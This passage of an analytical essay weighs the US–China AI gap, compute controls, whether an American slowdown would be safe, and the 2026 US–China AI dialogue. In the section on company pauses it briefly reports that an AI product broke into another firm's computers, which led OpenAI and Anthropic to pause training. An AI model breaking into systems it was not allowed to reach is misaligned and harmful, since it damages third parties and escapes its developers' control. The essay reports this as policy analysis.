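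In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, written for the Chinese state-run Global Times, Qi (2026) cites a smaller figure from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, a performance gap of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models. The two figures need not conflict, since a 2.7% gap would amount to about six and a half months if the best American score were rising by 5% a year.

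The gap between countries is also easy to confuse with the gap between open and closed models. Most of China's best-known models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, while the leading American companies keep their best models closed. Comparing the best open model with the best closed one therefore partly measures what companies choose to publish. Anthropic reports that Chinese labs now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves, and if so, such a comparison makes China look further behind than it is. It can also make China look closer than it is, because American companies sometimes hold back their strongest models, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

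The gap in computing power is much wider. 80,000 Hours puts the American total at roughly 16 times China's, and an analysis that Anthropic cites expects Huawei to produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The six-month lead is shorter than this advantage would suggest. ChinaTalk explains the difference by comparing Chinese labs to cyclists who save effort by riding close behind the leader. They can train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that American labs have shown to work, and rent American chips abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. On that estimate, American companies have lost about half their potential lead.

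Because of the leak, a slowdown would erode the American lead more slowly than it first appears. Suppose American progress fell to half speed while Chinese progress continued at its current speed. A lead of six and a half months would be gone in 13 months. But if China also slowed to three-quarters of its current speed, because it had less new American work to copy, the lead would last 26 months. The United States would then have slowed China without an attack or a new export control.

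ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. Under the first, which limits computing power or the use of AI to do AI research, the United States would lose a chunk of its lead but probably not all of it. Each step forward takes several times more computing power than the last, so even a large cut in computing power reduces the lead only modestly. For example, if American labs gave up half their computing power, a 16-to-1 advantage would fall to 8 to 1. Measured in doublings, as such growth usually is, the advantage would fall from four to three. Under the second kind, labs would delay the release of finished models for more testing. This might not reduce the lead at all, because Chinese labs would have to wait for those models too.

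ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate its own companies without first reaching an agreement with China. This is a stronger case for American restraint than Amodei made, but it rests on rough estimates of how much Chinese labs depend on copying. If they depend on it less than ChinaTalk thinks, the example's 13 months would be closer to the truth. The argument also weakens one reason for chip controls, since a leader that can already slow down safely has less need to widen its lead first.

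### Evidence for a monopoly motive

American officials and Amodei have said openly that they want a lead, but it is harder to establish whether they are seeking a monopoly.

The most suspicious feature of the record may be that support for chip controls persisted as the reasons for it changed. In 2022 the reason for restricting chips was China's military. In May 2026 Anthropic's reasons were mainly repression, military power and misuse. By September Amodei was most worried about losing control of AI, including his own company's, but he still wanted chip controls. A Chinese official could conclude that the reasons were found after the controls had been chosen. But if chip controls really have several outputs, one person can innocently support them for different reasons at different times.

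Commercial interest is the other main ground for suspicion. When Amodei published his essay, Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that The New Indian Express expected to exceed $2 trillion. Its Chinese competitors sell cheaper models or give them away. They have not taken much of the market so far. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. But Anthropic's investors would prefer that the Chinese companies not gain more of the market.

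American technology companies have also cited Chinese competition when asking the government for favours. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this back to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told senators that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Defence contractors made similar arguments for more military spending on AI. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which sells data to AI developers, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War". Transformer acknowledges that some people making these arguments believe them.

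However, commercial interest can explain conflicting positions on AI policy. Zuckerberg cited China as a reason for lighter regulation, and Amodei wants chip controls together with more regulation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants fewer chip controls because he sells chips. Since commercial interest fits all three positions, it can't show which of them is insincere. But it is a reason for other countries to want evidence about AI risks from someone other than an AI company.

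### Evidence against it

Trump's rejection of a slowdown shows at least that the proposal was not a U.S. government plan. China Daily's "coordinated play" could refer only to the companies. If the government had wanted to use safety as an excuse to hold China back, it would have had reason to welcome Amodei's essay, but Trump denounced it.

Experts told the Global Times that supporters and opponents of a slowdown share the aim of containing China. One expert, Ma Jihua, said companies call for a slowdown to keep competitors from narrowing the gap. The experts are right that both camps want to preserve the American lead. But if slowing down and refusing to slow down both count as containment, neither choice can be evidence of an aim to contain China.

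Ma also predicted that "No company will actually slow down," but two already had, briefly. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and it kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability. In late September OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that results from internal safety tests had led the company to shelve a model it had planned to release in October.

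The pauses are good evidence that both companies were worried about their own systems, but weaker evidence about the lead. Two weeks is about 7% of a lead of six and a half months, and a company whose product has just broken into another firm's computers has legal and commercial reasons to stop and fix it. Neither company offered to extend its pause until China caught up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. If true, that would be better evidence of sincerity than a two-week pause, but the claim comes from Anthropic's own chief executive and concerns competition with other American firms as much as with China.

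The chip sales that Trump permitted are stronger evidence against a monopoly motive, at least for his government. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* describes the H200 as still available under licence in late 2026. His officials may have expected Chinese companies to become dependent on American chips and stop developing their own, as Lutnick hoped. That could preserve American control of the chip market, but selling chips to Chinese companies would be a strange way to monopolise advanced AI.

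On this evidence, the American government looks like a state that wants to stay ahead but will trade away some of its lead if it gets enough in return. Anthropic appears to fear both a Chinese lead and its own technology, and it stands to profit from a policy that addresses the first fear. Neither fits the strict definition of monopoly-seeking very well. But Beijing may see little practical difference between a rival that wants a monopoly and one that wants as large a lead as possible.

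### What the US–China dialogue produced

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two governments would begin regular talks, with the next round due by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. China's version of the agreement uses "AI" instead, but the passages from the two versions quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are otherwise almost identical. Both governments promised to discuss risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

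*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published on 11 November by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the channel will let either side warn the other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such a channel could prevent one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. It is useful to both sides and requires little of them, so each has a reason to take part even if it distrusts the other. For the same reason, a government's participation is weak evidence that it would accept anything more demanding.

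The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI take major military actions on its own. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency, that Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. But VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The understanding that Biden and Xi reached in November 2024 was narrower, covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it appeared in writing.

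By December 2026 the dialogue had produced a promise to share warnings and an unwritten understanding about weapons. Neither government had announced a limit on how fast it would develop AI. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology in a speech there.

In his November essay, Amodei welcomed the incident channel and again supported both coordination with China on safety and "holding the line on export controls". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American research and cultural organisation, had said in September that from Beijing's point of view, it is unclear what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power. The two governments have announced nothing since then that resolves this difficulty.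 One possible solution would be for the United States to offer to relax some chip controls in return for limits that both sides could check, but it would have to give up part of the lead that its officials have spent four years trying to extend.
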